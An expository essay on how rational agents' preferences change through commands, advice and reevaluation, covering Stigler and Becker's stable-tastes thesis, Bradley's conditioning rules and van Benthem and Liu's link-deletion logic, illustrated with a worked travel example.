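# How a rational agent's preferences change through authority, advice and reevaluation, and how to model the change

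## What counts as a change of preference

A preference is an agent's comparison of two things by how much it wants them or how good it takes them to be. Someone may prefer tea to coffee, or a world at peace to a world at war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates preferences from beliefs, which concern matters of fact, and from verdicts such as "good", which assess one thing on its own. A preference also belongs to a particular agent, unlike the claim "tea is better", which need not be about anyone.

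Decision theorists study how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Roughly, they count an agent as rational when its wants are consistent with one another and its choices fit its wants and beliefs. For most of the field's history, decision theorists have assumed that an agent's wants don't change (David Strohmaier and Michael Messerli, *Preference Change*, 2023). The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright brought up changes of preference in *The Logic of Preference* (1963) but did not explore them thoroughly (Fenrong Liu, *Von Wright's "The Logic of Preference" revisited*, 2010).

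In *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, Johan van Benthem and Fenrong Liu (2007) named three causes of preference change. Preferences "change through commands of moral authorities, suggestions from friends who give good advice", they wrote, "or just changes in our own evaluation of worlds and actions". Before comparing these causes, it helps to define what counts as a change of preference.

### Orderings and gaps

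Van Benthem and Liu's own example is a person choosing between taking a trip and staying at home. Call her Nora. Logicians describe her situation in terms of worlds, where a world is one complete way things could turn out, down to the weather and the state of Nora's kitchen. Two worlds are enough to begin with: s, in which she stays, and t, in which she takes the trip. The expression "s ≤ t" means that t is at least as good as s in her eyes. Her preference ordering is the whole collection of such comparisons. Between any two worlds there are four possibilities, which van Benthem (2008), in *For Better or for Worse*, lists:

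- s ≤ t holds and t ≤ s does not: Nora strictly prefers the trip.
- t ≤ s holds and s ≤ t does not: she strictly prefers staying.
- Both hold: she is indifferent.
- Neither holds: the two worlds are incomparable for her.

People often confuse the last two, since in both cases Nora shrugs when asked which she would rather do. The difference shows when one option improves slightly. If she is truly indifferent, a free lunch on the train should make her prefer the trip. If she cannot compare a week in the mountains with a week of quiet, she may well still have no preference after the lunch is added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives harder cases. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

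An ordering is connected (many authors say "complete") when it has no incomparable pairs. If Nora's ordering has gaps, a change can consist in acquiring a preference where she had none, or in losing one without acquiring its opposite. Some gaps are only apparent, because she has a settled ranking that she has not yet noticed. When a little introspection brings it out, she has discovered a preference, and it would be odd to say that she has changed one. Other gaps could close in either direction, and when Nora makes up her mind about one of these, she adds something new to her ordering.

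An ordering is transitive when s ≤ t and t ≤ u together imply s ≤ u. If a visit to her sister is at least as good as the trip, and the trip is at least as good as staying, then the visit must be at least as good as staying. The best-known argument for this requirement concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any swap she likes. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. The argument assumes that she will always pay something for a swap she likes, and people dispute that. There are also apparent counterexamples to transitivity. In one, a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may well be indifferent between each cup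 and the next, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

Van Benthem and Liu require transitivity but not connectedness in their models, because they want to allow for an agent who cannot compare two worlds.

### Putting numbers on preferences

A utility is a number that shows how strongly an agent wants an outcome. If the numbers only have to rank outcomes, any numbers in the right order will do, so 3, 2, 1 carry the same information as 900, 5, 4. Such numbers exist only if the ordering is connected and transitive, which is one reason decision theorists usually assume both.

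Choosing under uncertainty calls for more, because the sizes of the gaps between the numbers begin to matter. Suppose that Nora does not know whether it will rain, and thinks rain and fine weather equally likely. The statistician Leonard Savage analysed decisions of this kind into acts (go or stay), states of the world (fine or wet) and consequences (one for each combination). An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible consequences, with each weighted by its probability. With some invented figures:

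| | Fine (probability 0.5) | Rain (probability 0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the trip | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Stay at home | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The trip comes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, the same as staying, so Nora is indifferent between the two acts. But she does rank the consequences, with a sunny trip best, an evening at home next, and a wet trip worst.

Nora's utilities can change without her preferences changing. Doubling all of them, for example, only changes the scale. Her preferences can also change while her ranking of consequences stays the same. If she grows keener on sunny trips, so that the 10 becomes 14, the consequences keep their order, but the expected utility of the trip rises to 8 and she now prefers to go. A model that records only which worlds are better than others cannot represent this change. Van Benthem and Liu acknowledge this limit in their own model, granting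 that many settings call for finer distinctions in the intensity of preferences.

### Derived and fundamental preferences

If Nora's utilities stay the same but a weather forecast leads her to think fine weather 80 per cent likely, the trip's expected utility rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and again she prefers to go. It may seem that she wants exactly what she wanted before and has only learned how to get it.

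Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this with two lottery tickets. Somebody holds one in each hand and offers you your pick. You are indifferent until you learn that the left-hand ticket is the winning one, and then you prefer it. You wanted a winning ticket all along, and that preference, together with your new belief, yields a preference for the left-hand ticket. Philosophers call a preference derived if it follows from the agent's other preferences and beliefs in this way, and fundamental if it does not. (Some authors say "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" instead.) In Savage's scheme, the news about the ticket changes the probabilities of the states but not the utilities of the consequences.

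To tell which preferences are fundamental, Strohmaier and Messerli suggest asking for justifications until they run out. Someone might prefer the left ticket because it wins, and prefer a winning ticket because of the money. When the answer becomes "I just like it better", the questioner has probably found a fundamental preference. People can differ in which preferences are fundamental. One believer wants to do good, thinks that God commands the good, and therefore wants to obey God's commands. Another wants above all to obey God, thinks that God commands doing good, and therefore wants to do good. The two may behave alike all their lives, even though obedience is a fundamental preference only for the second.

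A derived preference can also change without new information. If you stopped caring whether you were rich or poor, you would lose interest in the left-hand ticket without learning anything about the tickets.

Information changes a derived preference in the lottery example, but it can also change fundamental preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loves parties until a letter tells her that someone dear to her has died, and the shock makes her lose her taste for company. The news caused her new preference but does not justify it in the way that news of the winning number justifies picking the left-hand ticket. His death is not much of a reason to think that evenings with friends are worth less than she thought. It would be a good reason if she had gone to parties only to see him, and then the change would be derived. In the example as given, the letter changed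 her fundamental preferences directly, much as an illness might have done.

Some economists draw the line elsewhere. On the philosopher Richard Bradley's reading, the economist Ken Binmore counts a preference as intrinsic only if nothing the agent could learn would change it. By that standard, the love of parties was never intrinsic. Economists who deny that basic tastes change would look for some deeper want, perhaps for enjoyment, that stayed constant while her circumstances changed. Strohmaier and Messerli ask only whether a preference rests on other preferences at the time the agent has it. That test seems more useful, since very few human wants would stay the same whatever the person learned.

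The discussion so far treats preferences as states of mind that help to cause choices. Many economists have instead thought of them as patterns in choices. Someone watching Nora would see her pack a bag whether she had read a forecast or grown keener on sunshine. Her other choices could help distinguish the two explanations, since reading the forecast should also make her more willing to bet on a dry weekend. But some preferences are for things a person can't choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the preference for winning a particular lottery prize, where a person can choose whether to buy a ticket but not whether to win.

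### One trip, three causes

Take Nora once more at the point where she is indifferent between going and staying.

Suppose first that the head of the relief organisation Nora works for orders her to go. Van Benthem and Liu say that a command makes worlds in which the agent complies better than worlds in which she does not, with the proviso "if we accept the preference induced by the issuer". The proviso matters because an order may give Nora a duty to travel without changing what she wants, so that she goes reluctantly or does not go. Tomoyuki Yamada (2008), in *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences*, separates the two effects. Commanding somebody changes her obligations by convention, much as signing a contract does, whereas a change in what she wants is a further effect on her mind that may or may not follow. If Nora's preference does change, the change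 may be derived from preferences she already had. Perhaps she expects to lose her job if she stays, and she has always ranked "at home and unemployed" below a wet week away. Or perhaps she adopts her superior's ranking and would now rather go even if nobody were checking.

In the second version a friend says, "Let's take a trip!" The suggestion creates no duty and carries no penalty. Nora had been indifferent, so when she takes the suggestion she loses any inclination to stay and comes to prefer the trip. Acceptance matters here too. In van Benthem's example, if you tell me to drink beer rather than wine, I come to prefer beer if I accept what you say. Advice often carries information as well. If the friend has seen the forecast, or knows from past holidays that Nora always enjoys herself once she is on the train, then much of the change is of the lottery-ticket sort. If Nora simply warms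 to the idea because her friend proposed it, it is harder to find a belief that explains the change.

In the third version, nobody says anything to Nora. Sitting at home, she notices that the quiet she used to treasure has begun to bore her. The value of staying falls from 6 to 4 while the trip remains at 6, so she now wants to go. This looks like a fundamental change if she valued quiet for its own sake. But people can also change their minds through planning. Van Benthem and Liu describe an agent who keeps the same goals and gradually forms preferences among actions as she learns which of them lead there. If Nora had instead worked out that the trip was her best chance of seeing an old friend, her new preference would be derived, even though it came from her alone.

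So the cause of a change in preference does not determine what kind of change it is. An order, a suggestion or an hour's reflection can each change Nora's preferences by changing her beliefs, and each can also change what she wants for its own sake.

### How, whether and what then

Three different questions arise about any of these episodes, and writers on preference change do not always say which of them they are answering.

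One question is how the event changes Nora's old ordering: which comparisons it removes, which it adds, and what happens to the rest, such as her ranking of the trip against the visit to her sister. A logician can answer this without deciding whether she was wise to listen.

Another question is whether the change is reasonable. Nora's new ordering may be transitive and fit her friend's advice even though the friend has poor judgement about holidays. A derived preference that rests on a false or careless belief is faulty for that reason, which partly answers the question. Many philosophers, following David Hume, have held that fundamental preferences cannot be criticised as unreasonable so long as the agent's preferences are consistent with one another, but others disagree.

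The remaining question is how to choose when one expects one's preferences to change. Wolfgang Spohn (2009), in *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail*, separates this question from whether preference change falls under rationality at all. Suppose Nora likes her quiet life but suspects that a month abroad would leave her restless at home for years. She has to decide this week whether to book, and if she goes, she may no longer prefer that life when she returns.

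## Whether a change of preference is only new information

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) advised their fellow economists never to be content with the explanation that someone's tastes have changed. Most people would give that explanation if Nora came back from a month abroad and could no longer stand her quiet evenings. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes, which people usually take as advice to drop an argument once it comes down to a difference of taste. Stigler and Becker took it to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everybody.

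On this view, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices, incomes, skills or knowledge that explains it. Even Nora's boredom would need such an explanation. If her evenings no longer please her, the evenings or her ability to enjoy them must have changed.

Stigler and Becker did not think they could prove this, and they admitted that anyone could list things it had yet to explain, such as inflation. They asked readers to judge it by whether economists who assume stable and shared tastes explain more than those who don't. To make their case, they chose behaviour that seems especially hard to reconcile with it, including addiction and fashion.

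### Heroin, music and fashion

Economists usually write utility as a function of the goods a household buys. Stigler and Becker's main device is to write it instead as a function of "commodities", which the household makes from goods, time and skill. A listener, for instance, produces the appreciation of music from recordings, free time and a trained ear. A commodity has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", the money and time it takes the household to produce one more unit. If the shadow price changes, behaviour can change without any change in the utility function.

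The economist Alfred Marshall wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to grow. Stigler and Becker reply that the man's ear improves while his taste stays the same. Each hour of listening gives him more appreciation than it used to, so appreciation takes less time to get and he consumes more of it. The same explanation could apply to Nora, who may have become good at travelling.

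Heroin has the opposite effect. Each use reduces the user's capacity to get the commodity, "euphoria", from later doses. Euphoria therefore becomes more expensive, and the user consumes less of it. He may still take more heroin, as some invented figures show. Suppose that one dose a day gives 10 units of euphoria at first and only 5 later, so that the price of euphoria, measured in doses, doubles. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 now needs 1.6 doses a day, while one who cuts back to 4 units needs only 0.8. Economists call the first user's demand inelastic, because he cuts back proportionately less than the price rises. His heroin use grows and he looks like an addict, although he wants euphoria as much as before.

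Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes addiction, not the reverse, as people commonly think. They also conclude that a tax on a harmful addictive good, or a crackdown on its dealers, will mostly take money from addicts and reduce their use only a little, and that a user who accurately foresaw the harm and took heroin anyway is better off than if somebody had stopped him. The claim about heroin follows from assuming that the user's tastes never change, and it requires foresight that few first-time users can have.

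The heroin model also leaves out the fact that heroin acts on the nervous system. If preferences are states of mind that depend on the brain, it would be surprising if the drug changed how much euphoria a dose produces but none of the user's fundamental preferences.

In fashion, the commodity is social distinction. Stigler and Becker write a person's distinction as R = D + h, where D is what her social surroundings give her and h is what she adds through her own efforts, such as buying the right coat. Distinction is scarce, so when her neighbours dress better, D falls and she has to spend more on h to compensate. She may drop last year's coat without liking its look any less, because it no longer earns her any distinction. The model predicts that fashions will be strongest in visible goods that wear out quickly. Clothes are subject to fashion but pistons are not, and furniture is more so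 than housing. The model also predicts that a person's spending on fashion will rise more when everyone grows richer than when she alone does, because her rivals' spending lowers her D.

The thesis combines two claims, that each person's tastes are stable and that different people's tastes are much alike. Fashion shows how the first could be true without the second. *Chunky Shoes* (2013) presents a model in which people differ in how much they want to stand out. Nonconformists take up a new style first. As it spreads, it attracts the "wanna be's", and under certain conditions the conformists follow. If people also have private preferences for particular styles, fashions can come and go in cycles. Nobody's tastes change in this model, but its results depend largely on the differences between people. Of the two claims, stability is the one that matters for preference change.

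Information matters most in the case of advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertisers create wants. Stigler and Becker answer that advertisers supply knowledge, "real or fancied", which leads a buyer to think that she will get more of some commodity, such as prestige, from each unit of the product. Her new preference for the brand is derived, and it may rest on a false belief. The heroin user's capacity, by contrast, has changed, though he may have learned nothing. So "tastes never change" is a broader claim than "only information changes". Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, later gave such capacities a larger role, arguing that past experience builds up a stock of "personal capital" and the influence of other people a stock of "social capital".

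### Desirability

The philosopher Richard Bradley examined the thesis more formally in *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* (2009). Each of the three models is a kind of conditioning, a rule for recomputing all of an agent's degrees of belief and desire after some of them have changed. They differ in which changes can start the recomputing. Bradley had worked out the equations in *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007).

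The equations use the decision theory of Richard Jeffrey, in which an agent has attitudes to propositions, including propositions about what she herself will do. For any proposition X, p(X) is her degree of belief that X is true, from 0 to 1. Her desirability for X, written v(X), measures how welcome the news that X is true would be. She already knows that it will either rain or not rain, so hearing it is no news, and the natural desirability for such a certainty is zero. The letter T stands for a certainty of this kind. If X and Y cannot both be true, Jeffrey requires that

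v(X or Y) = [v(X) p(X) + v(Y) p(Y)] / p(X or Y)

The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each way is.

Nora's earlier utilities were 10 for a trip in fine weather, 2 for a trip in the rain, and 6 for staying at home in either. Suppose she thinks rain and fine weather are equally likely and, because she hasn't decided, gives herself an even chance of going whatever the weather. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 0.25, and their average utility is 6. Subtracting 6 from each utility gives T a desirability of 0. A fine trip then has a desirability of 4, a wet trip −4, and staying at home 0. By Jeffrey's rule, the trip has a desirability of 0, the same as staying at home, so she is indifferent, as before. The news that it will be fine has a desirability of 2, halfway between a fine trip and staying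 at home in fine weather, and the news of rain has a desirability of −2.

### Three kinds of conditioning

In **classical conditioning**, the agent learns for certain that some proposition A is true, and learns nothing else. Write q for her new degrees of belief, w for her new desirabilities, and AX for "A and X are both true". Then

q(X) = p(X | A) = p(AX) / p(A)

w(X) = v(X | A) = v(AX) − v(A) + v(T)

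The expression p(X | A) is her old degree of belief in X on the supposition that A is true, and v(X | A) is her old desirability for X on the same supposition. The subtraction prevents her from counting A twice. For Nora, the news "it will be fine and I am going" is worth 4, of which the fine weather accounts for 2. Once she knows about the weather, the news that she is going is worth only the other 2. (Some writers, Jeffrey among them, leave out the subtraction and use v(AX) alone, which moves the zero point but leaves the ranking as it was.)

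So if Nora learns that it will certainly be fine, the desirability of the trip rises from 0 to 4 − 2 = 2, that of staying at home falls from 0 to 0 − 2 = −2, and she now wants to go.

Bradley's example is a guest who prefers to take white wine to a dinner if the hosts are serving fish, and red if they are serving meat. He telephones, learns that it will be fish, and takes white. He already had both conditional preferences, and the call only told him which to act on. Classical conditioning always works like this. When the agent learns A, her attitudes on the supposition that A is true must stay the same, a requirement Bradley calls rigidity. Rigidity can fail when the way she learns A affects her directly. Someone who learns about the effects of alcohol by drinking a lot of it, or discovers a snake in the house by treading on it, may end up with attitudes that do not follow from the fact learned.

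In **Jeffrey conditioning**, nothing needs to become certain. The agent's degrees of belief shift across a set of propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, exactly one of which must be true. With Σ meaning "add up over all the Aᵢ", the rules are

q(X) = Σ p(X | Aᵢ) q(Aᵢ)

w(X) = Σ v(XAᵢ) q(Aᵢ | X) − k, where k = Σ v(Aᵢ) q(Aᵢ) − v(T)

The number k measures how much better the world now looks than Nora had expected. Suppose she becomes 80 per cent sure of fine weather. Then k = 2 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.2. The trip comes to 4 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 − 1.2 = 1.2, and staying at home comes to 0 − 1.2 = −1.2. The trip is ahead by 2.4, the same as the difference between the expected utilities of 8.4 and 6 calculated earlier from the same forecast.

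A forecast could produce this shift, but Nora may also raise her estimate without learning any new fact, if she thinks it over and realises that she has always been too gloomy about the weather in June. This is why Bradley says that Jeffrey conditioning allows changes in an agent's prior beliefs as well as in her information. The shift can also be reversed, with Nora going from 80 per cent back to 50. Classical conditioning on fine weather can't be reversed, because it reduces the probability of rain to zero and no later conditioning can raise it.

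A change of belief can alter a preference in two ways. It can change what an agent expects an option to cause, as it would if Bradley learned that red wine reduces the risk of a heart attack and white wine does not. It can also change the agent's view of conditions that the choice doesn't affect, as Nora's forecast does. Rain is just as likely whether she travels or not, but it would spoil the trip and make no difference to an evening at home.

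But neither rule can change how much Nora prefers a wet evening at home to a wet trip, however much her beliefs about the weather change. At the start she prefers the evening at home by 4 points. After the forecast the figures are −1.2 and −5.2, so the gap is still 4. Her beliefs about the weather alter only how much weight this comparison gets.

**Generalised conditioning** removes this limit. The rule for belief is the same as in Jeffrey conditioning, and the rule for desirability becomes

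w(X) = Σ [v(XAᵢ) + w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] q(Aᵢ | X)

The new part is w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ), the change in how much the agent wants each Aᵢ. Under Jeffrey conditioning this change is −k for every Aᵢ and follows from her beliefs. Here it can differ from one Aᵢ to another and need not come from any belief.

Suppose Nora's beliefs stay as they were at the start, but quiet has begun to bore her so much that an evening at home drops from 6 to 1 on the original scale. This shifts the desirability of "I go" and "I stay". With T kept at zero, going rises from 0 to 2.5 and staying falls from 0 to −2.5. A wet trip comes to −4 + 2.5 − 0 = −1.5, and a wet evening at home comes to 0 − 2.5 − 0 = −2.5. For the first time, she prefers a wet trip to a wet evening at home.

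| Desirability of | At the start | Sure of fine weather (classical) | 80 per cent sure (Jeffrey) | Bored by quiet (generalised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trip | 0 | 2 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Staying at home | 0 | −2 | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| A fine trip | 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 6.5 |
| A fine evening at home | 0 | −2 | −1.2 | −2.5 |
| A wet trip | −4 | ruled out | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| A wet evening at home | 0 | ruled out | −1.2 | −2.5 |

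Nora packs her bag in all three cases, but only the change of desire reverses the order of the last two rows.

### Describing the outcomes more finely

Someone who believes that tastes are stable can describe the outcomes more finely and explain the apparent change of desire as a change of belief. "A wet evening at home" is not a complete outcome, because Nora's evenings can go in more than one way. Suppose that on some of them a neighbour comes round for chess, and that on the original scale she values an evening with the neighbour at 8 and an evening alone at −2. If the neighbour comes four evenings in five, an evening at home is worth 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 2 = 6. If Nora now expects a visit only three evenings in ten, it is worth 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 2 = 1, which is exactly the fall that seemed to need a change of desire.

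Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from*, set out a general way to treat a change of preference as new information. One describes the alternatives so finely that the agent's preferences among them can stay fixed, then treats each old alternative as a gamble over the new ones. Any apparent change of taste then becomes a change in the odds. They think this works for some changes but not all, and they give several reasons.

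For a change of preference to be only new information, the agent must already have given each of the finer outcomes some probability. If it had never occurred to Nora that quiet could bore her, she had no probability to revise.

Some people protect themselves from their own future choices. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would want the wine he now prefers not to drink. If his preferences were stable and he expected only to learn things, he would have no such reason to keep away. Stigler and Becker did not discuss a case like this, but they said they knew of no significant behaviour that economists had come to understand better by assuming that a want grows stronger as the time for satisfying it approaches.

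Dietrich and List also point out that people switch back and forth between preferences. Learning eliminates possibilities, so an agent who only ever learns cannot keep returning to a preference she has given up unless the list of finer outcomes grows enormously. This argument is stronger against classical conditioning than against Jeffrey conditioning, because degrees of belief below certainty can rise and fall indefinitely. But if Nora hated quiet every Friday and loved it every Sunday, she would still need a belief that rose and fell every weekend, and the modeller would have to specify what that belief was about.

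Their last objection is that this strategy lets the economist keep a simple theory of tastes only by assuming an agent with an implausibly complicated mind. She must have beliefs and preferences about a vast number of finely distinguished outcomes, most of which no real person has ever considered.

The example of Nora's neighbour shows how the explanation can become ad hoc. The chess story is a good explanation if the neighbour has stopped coming. If he comes as often as ever, the economist has to find some other hidden difference between good and bad evenings, and can always make one up. As a last resort, the economist could divide the evenings into restful and tedious ones and say that Nora has learned to expect more tedium, but this would not explain away her change of taste. An evening is tedious because she does not enjoy it, so her new belief would be about that change. In *Becker's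 thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley argues more generally that the changes of belief we suppose to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace, and no better supported by evidence.

### Why not simply say that tastes changed?

Stigler and Becker would reply that explaining behavior by changes in taste is worse. They called unstable tastes "a convenient crutch to lean on when the analysis has bogged down". Tastes come with "endless degrees of freedom", so anybody can explain a rise in drinking by saying that people have come to like alcohol more, and a fall by saying that they have come to like it less. Explanations in terms of prices and incomes are harder to adjust to fit the outcome, because economic theory restricts what a change in price can do. In general, people buy less of a thing when its price rises.

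A result about generalised conditioning gives this complaint some support. *Preference change and conservatism* (Grüne-Yanoff 2011) reports that Bradley showed that any state of an agent's beliefs and desires can be turned into any other by generalised conditioning on some set of propositions Aᵢ. In Nora's case, one could take the four combinations of weather and travel and give each any new desirability. An economist who may choose the Aᵢ after seeing what happened can therefore fit any change.

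The remedy is to say in advance which propositions an event will affect. When only tastes change and beliefs stay put, the rule simplifies to

w(X) = v(X) + Σ [w(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] p(Aᵢ | X)

Every other proposition then gains or loses desirability according to how likely it makes each Aᵢ. Suppose Nora thinks that a rail strike would leave her a 90 per cent chance of staying at home. If her boredom has raised "I go" by 2.5 and lowered "I stay" by 2.5, news of a strike should become less welcome by 0.9 × 2.5 − 0.1 × 2.5 = 2 points. If she minds the strike no more than before, this account of her boredom is wrong. The test can refute a hypothesis about taste, but it cannot separate taste from information, because losing the neighbour's company would make her dread the strike in the same way.

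Dietrich and List answer the same complaint about their own theory, which traces changes of preference to the features of the options that an agent attends to. They argue that the theory makes testable predictions once it is combined with an assumption about which observable situations draw attention to which features. When such a prediction fails, one must give up either the theory or the assumption, as elsewhere in science.

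Neither side has yet shown that the other explains nothing. Stigler and Becker's advice is a good working rule, since without it an economist might never have asked how a new coat affects a person's standing. But as a claim that fundamental preferences never change, it needs more support than a set of models in which those preferences stay fixed.

### Evidence that could decide

The most direct evidence would come from asking people to compare outcomes with the relevant facts held fixed. Nora could say whether she would rather be away or at home if it rained, and whether her answer would change if the neighbour were certain to visit. If she now prefers a wet trip even to an evening of chess, changed expectations about the weather or the neighbour cannot explain it. Somebody could still propose a third fact, but one could then check what Nora believes about it by asking her for a forecast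 or offering her a bet.

For addiction, the commodity is hard to measure. Stigler and Becker's model implies that euphoria should fall while heroin use rises. It would count against the model if users took more and more heroin although each dose gave them as much euphoria as ever, and neither their incomes nor the price of the drug had changed. Stigler and Becker also proposed that high elasticity of demand suggests a beneficial addiction and low elasticity a harmful one. That would help to distinguish heroin from music, but it would not show that the user's tastes had stayed the same. Showing that would require knowing how much euphoria a dose produces for a given user at a given time, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that household production functions of this sort are very difficult to determine.

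Changes that follow an injury, an illness or a drug look like the best cases for a real change of taste, because they can happen without the person learning anything relevant. But an economist can still count the altered brain as a loss of capital. Stigler and Becker granted that they had "partly translated" unstable tastes into the variables of household production. If every change in a person counts as a change in what she can produce rather than in what she wants, the two views differ only in how they classify the change.

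We may still be able to tell the two apart in some cases. If the woman who stopped enjoying parties after someone dear to her died has the same tastes as before, and grief has only made enjoyment harder to come by, then she still wants what parties used to give her. Other things being equal, she should welcome a treatment that restored her capacity for it, just as Stigler and Becker's heroin user would be glad of a drug that made euphoria easy to reach again. If her fundamental preferences have changed, she may refuse the treatment even though she fully understands what it offers.

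## How taking advice changes an ordering of outcomes

When Nora takes her friend's suggestion of a trip, some of her old comparisons between outcomes no longer hold, whether he has informed her or changed her tastes. In the logic of van Benthem and Liu, a suggestion removes every comparison that goes against the advice and adds no new ones. This simple rule works well for someone who is indifferent, but less well for someone who has a view of her own.

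### Worlds, knowledge and preference

A model in this logic has a set of worlds and a list of the basic facts that hold in each, such as whether Nora takes the trip. It also has two relations between worlds, one for what she knows and one for what she prefers.

The knowledge relation s ~ t holds when Nora cannot tell from what she knows whether she is in s or in t. It groups together the worlds she cannot tell apart, and she knows a sentence if it is true in every world in the actual world's group. The preference relation is the transitive ordering ≤ from before, in which every world also counts as at least as good as itself (s ≤ s). A link from s to t is a comparison s ≤ t.

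Some sentences are true at a world because of what is true at other worlds. Logicians build them with modal operators. If φ is any sentence, then at a given world:

- Kφ means that Nora knows φ.
- ⟨pref⟩φ means that φ is true in some world at least as good as this one.
- [pref]φ means that φ is true in every world at least as good as this one.
- Eφ means that φ is true in some world or other, and Uφ that it is true in all of them.

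Van Benthem and Liu point out that neither preference operator means quite what "Nora prefers φ" means in English. The first is too weak because every world is at least as good as itself, which makes ⟨pref⟩φ true wherever φ is. The second is much too strong. Comparing two kinds of outcome requires combining operators. For example, U(ψ → ⟨pref⟩φ) means that for every world with ψ there is a world with φ that is at least as good. This is an optimist's way of preferring φ to ψ, because it compares the two by their best cases.

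### Deleting links

Van Benthem and Liu write ♯φ for the suggestion that φ. Taking it deletes every link from a world with φ to a world without φ. On each of those links, an outcome that goes against the advice had counted as at least as good as one that follows it. The worlds, the facts, the knowledge relation and all the other links stay as they were. If ≤* is the new ordering, then

s ≤* t exactly if s ≤ t, unless φ is true at s and false at t.

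Let s again be the world in which Nora stays at home and t the world in which she takes the trip. The suggestion of a trip deletes t ≤ s if that link is there. The result depends on where she started:

| Links before | Nora before | Links after | Nora after |
|---|---|---|---|
| s ≤ t and t ≤ s | Indifferent | s ≤ t | Prefers the trip |
| s ≤ t | Prefers the trip | s ≤ t | Prefers the trip |
| t ≤ s | Prefers staying | None | Cannot compare them |
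| None | Cannot compare them | None | Cannot compare them |

If Nora is indifferent between the two worlds, her ordering links them in both directions, so deleting one link leaves a strict preference. If she cannot compare them, there is no link to delete, and the suggestion does not change her ordering.

In the third row, the only link between the two outcomes goes against the advice. Van Benthem and Liu note in a longer version of their paper from 2005 that deleting such a link leaves the outcomes incomparable. If Nora wanted to stay at home, she no longer does, but she does not want to travel either. Most people would expect more of someone who had really taken their advice. An upgrade has to add links to make her prefer the trip whatever she preferred before, and this is how van Benthem and Liu model a command.

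With four worlds, the suggestion can affect some trips and not others. On Nora's original figures, a fine trip was worth 10, an evening at home 6 in any weather, and a wet trip 2. Leaving aside the links from each world to itself, there are seven:

| Link before the suggestion | After it |
|---|---|
| Wet trip ≤ fine evening at home | Deleted |
| Wet trip ≤ wet evening at home | Deleted |
| Wet trip ≤ fine trip | Kept |
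| Fine evening at home ≤ wet evening at home | Kept |
| Wet evening at home ≤ fine evening at home | Kept |
| Fine evening at home ≤ fine trip | Kept |
| Wet evening at home ≤ fine trip | Kept |

The fine trip is still best, and the two evenings at home are still equally good. The wet trip, which used to come last, is still worse than the fine trip, but Nora can no longer compare it with an evening at home. If she had started out indifferent between all four worlds, there would have been twelve links. The suggestion would have deleted four of them, leaving every trip better than every evening at home.

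Whether Nora now prefers going to staying, whatever the weather, depends on how she compares the two. If she compares their best cases, she prefers going because of the fine trip, as she did before the advice. If she is cautious, she compares their worst cases. Staying used to be ahead on that test, because even the worse evening at home beat a wet trip. The friend's advice deleted the two links that put staying ahead, so now neither option is ahead.

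### Why the new ordering is still transitive

Deleting some links but not others can make an ordering intransitive. If we deleted only the link from the wet trip to the fine trip, Nora would still rank a fine trip at least as high as an evening at home, and an evening at home at least as high as a wet trip, but she would no longer rank a fine trip at least as high as a wet one.

A suggestion never makes a transitive ordering intransitive. A suggestion that φ deletes exactly the links s ≤ u where φ is true at s and false at u. Suppose that s ≤ t and t ≤ u both survive. The old ordering was transitive, so it contained s ≤ u. If the suggestion had deleted that link, φ would be true at s and false at u, and one of the other two links would have been deleted as well: t ≤ u if φ is true at t, or s ≤ t if φ is false at t. Both survived, so s ≤ u must have survived too.

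Van Benthem and Liu show in *Deontic Logic and Preference Change* that taking a suggestion has the same effect as adding one more criterion to those the agent already uses. After the friend has spoken, Nora counts one outcome as at least as good as another only if it does at least as well both by her old ordering and by the new criterion, which is whether the outcome is a trip. She cannot compare a wet trip with an evening at home, because the trip does better by the new criterion but worse by her old ordering, and neither outranks the other. Her new ordering is transitive because the old ordering and the new criterion are each transitive.

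The new ordering need not be connected, though, and if it isn't, no utilities can represent it. Some people see this as a serious fault in modelling changes of preference by changing links. Van Benthem argues instead that if something as ordinary as a suggestion can leave an ordering with gaps, this shows how fragile the requirement of connectedness was. His argument seems right for someone torn between her own taste and her friend's, but less convincing for someone who listens to her friend and simply changes her mind.

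### Asleep or awake?

The next example concerns what Nora knows about her own preferences. Suppose she cannot tell whether she is asleep or awake, and she would rather be asleep. The model has two worlds, which she cannot tell apart, and one link between them, awake ≤ asleep.

The sentence ⟨pref⟩asleep means "in some world at least as good as this one, I am asleep". It is true in the waking world because the link ranks the sleeping world at least as high, and true in the sleeping world because that world is at least as good as itself. Since it is true in both worlds, Nora knows it. Then somebody suggests that waking life is not so bad, and her taking the suggestion removes the link. The sentence is still true in the sleeping world but is now false in the waking one. Nora doesn't know which world she is in, so she no longer knows whether the sentence is true.

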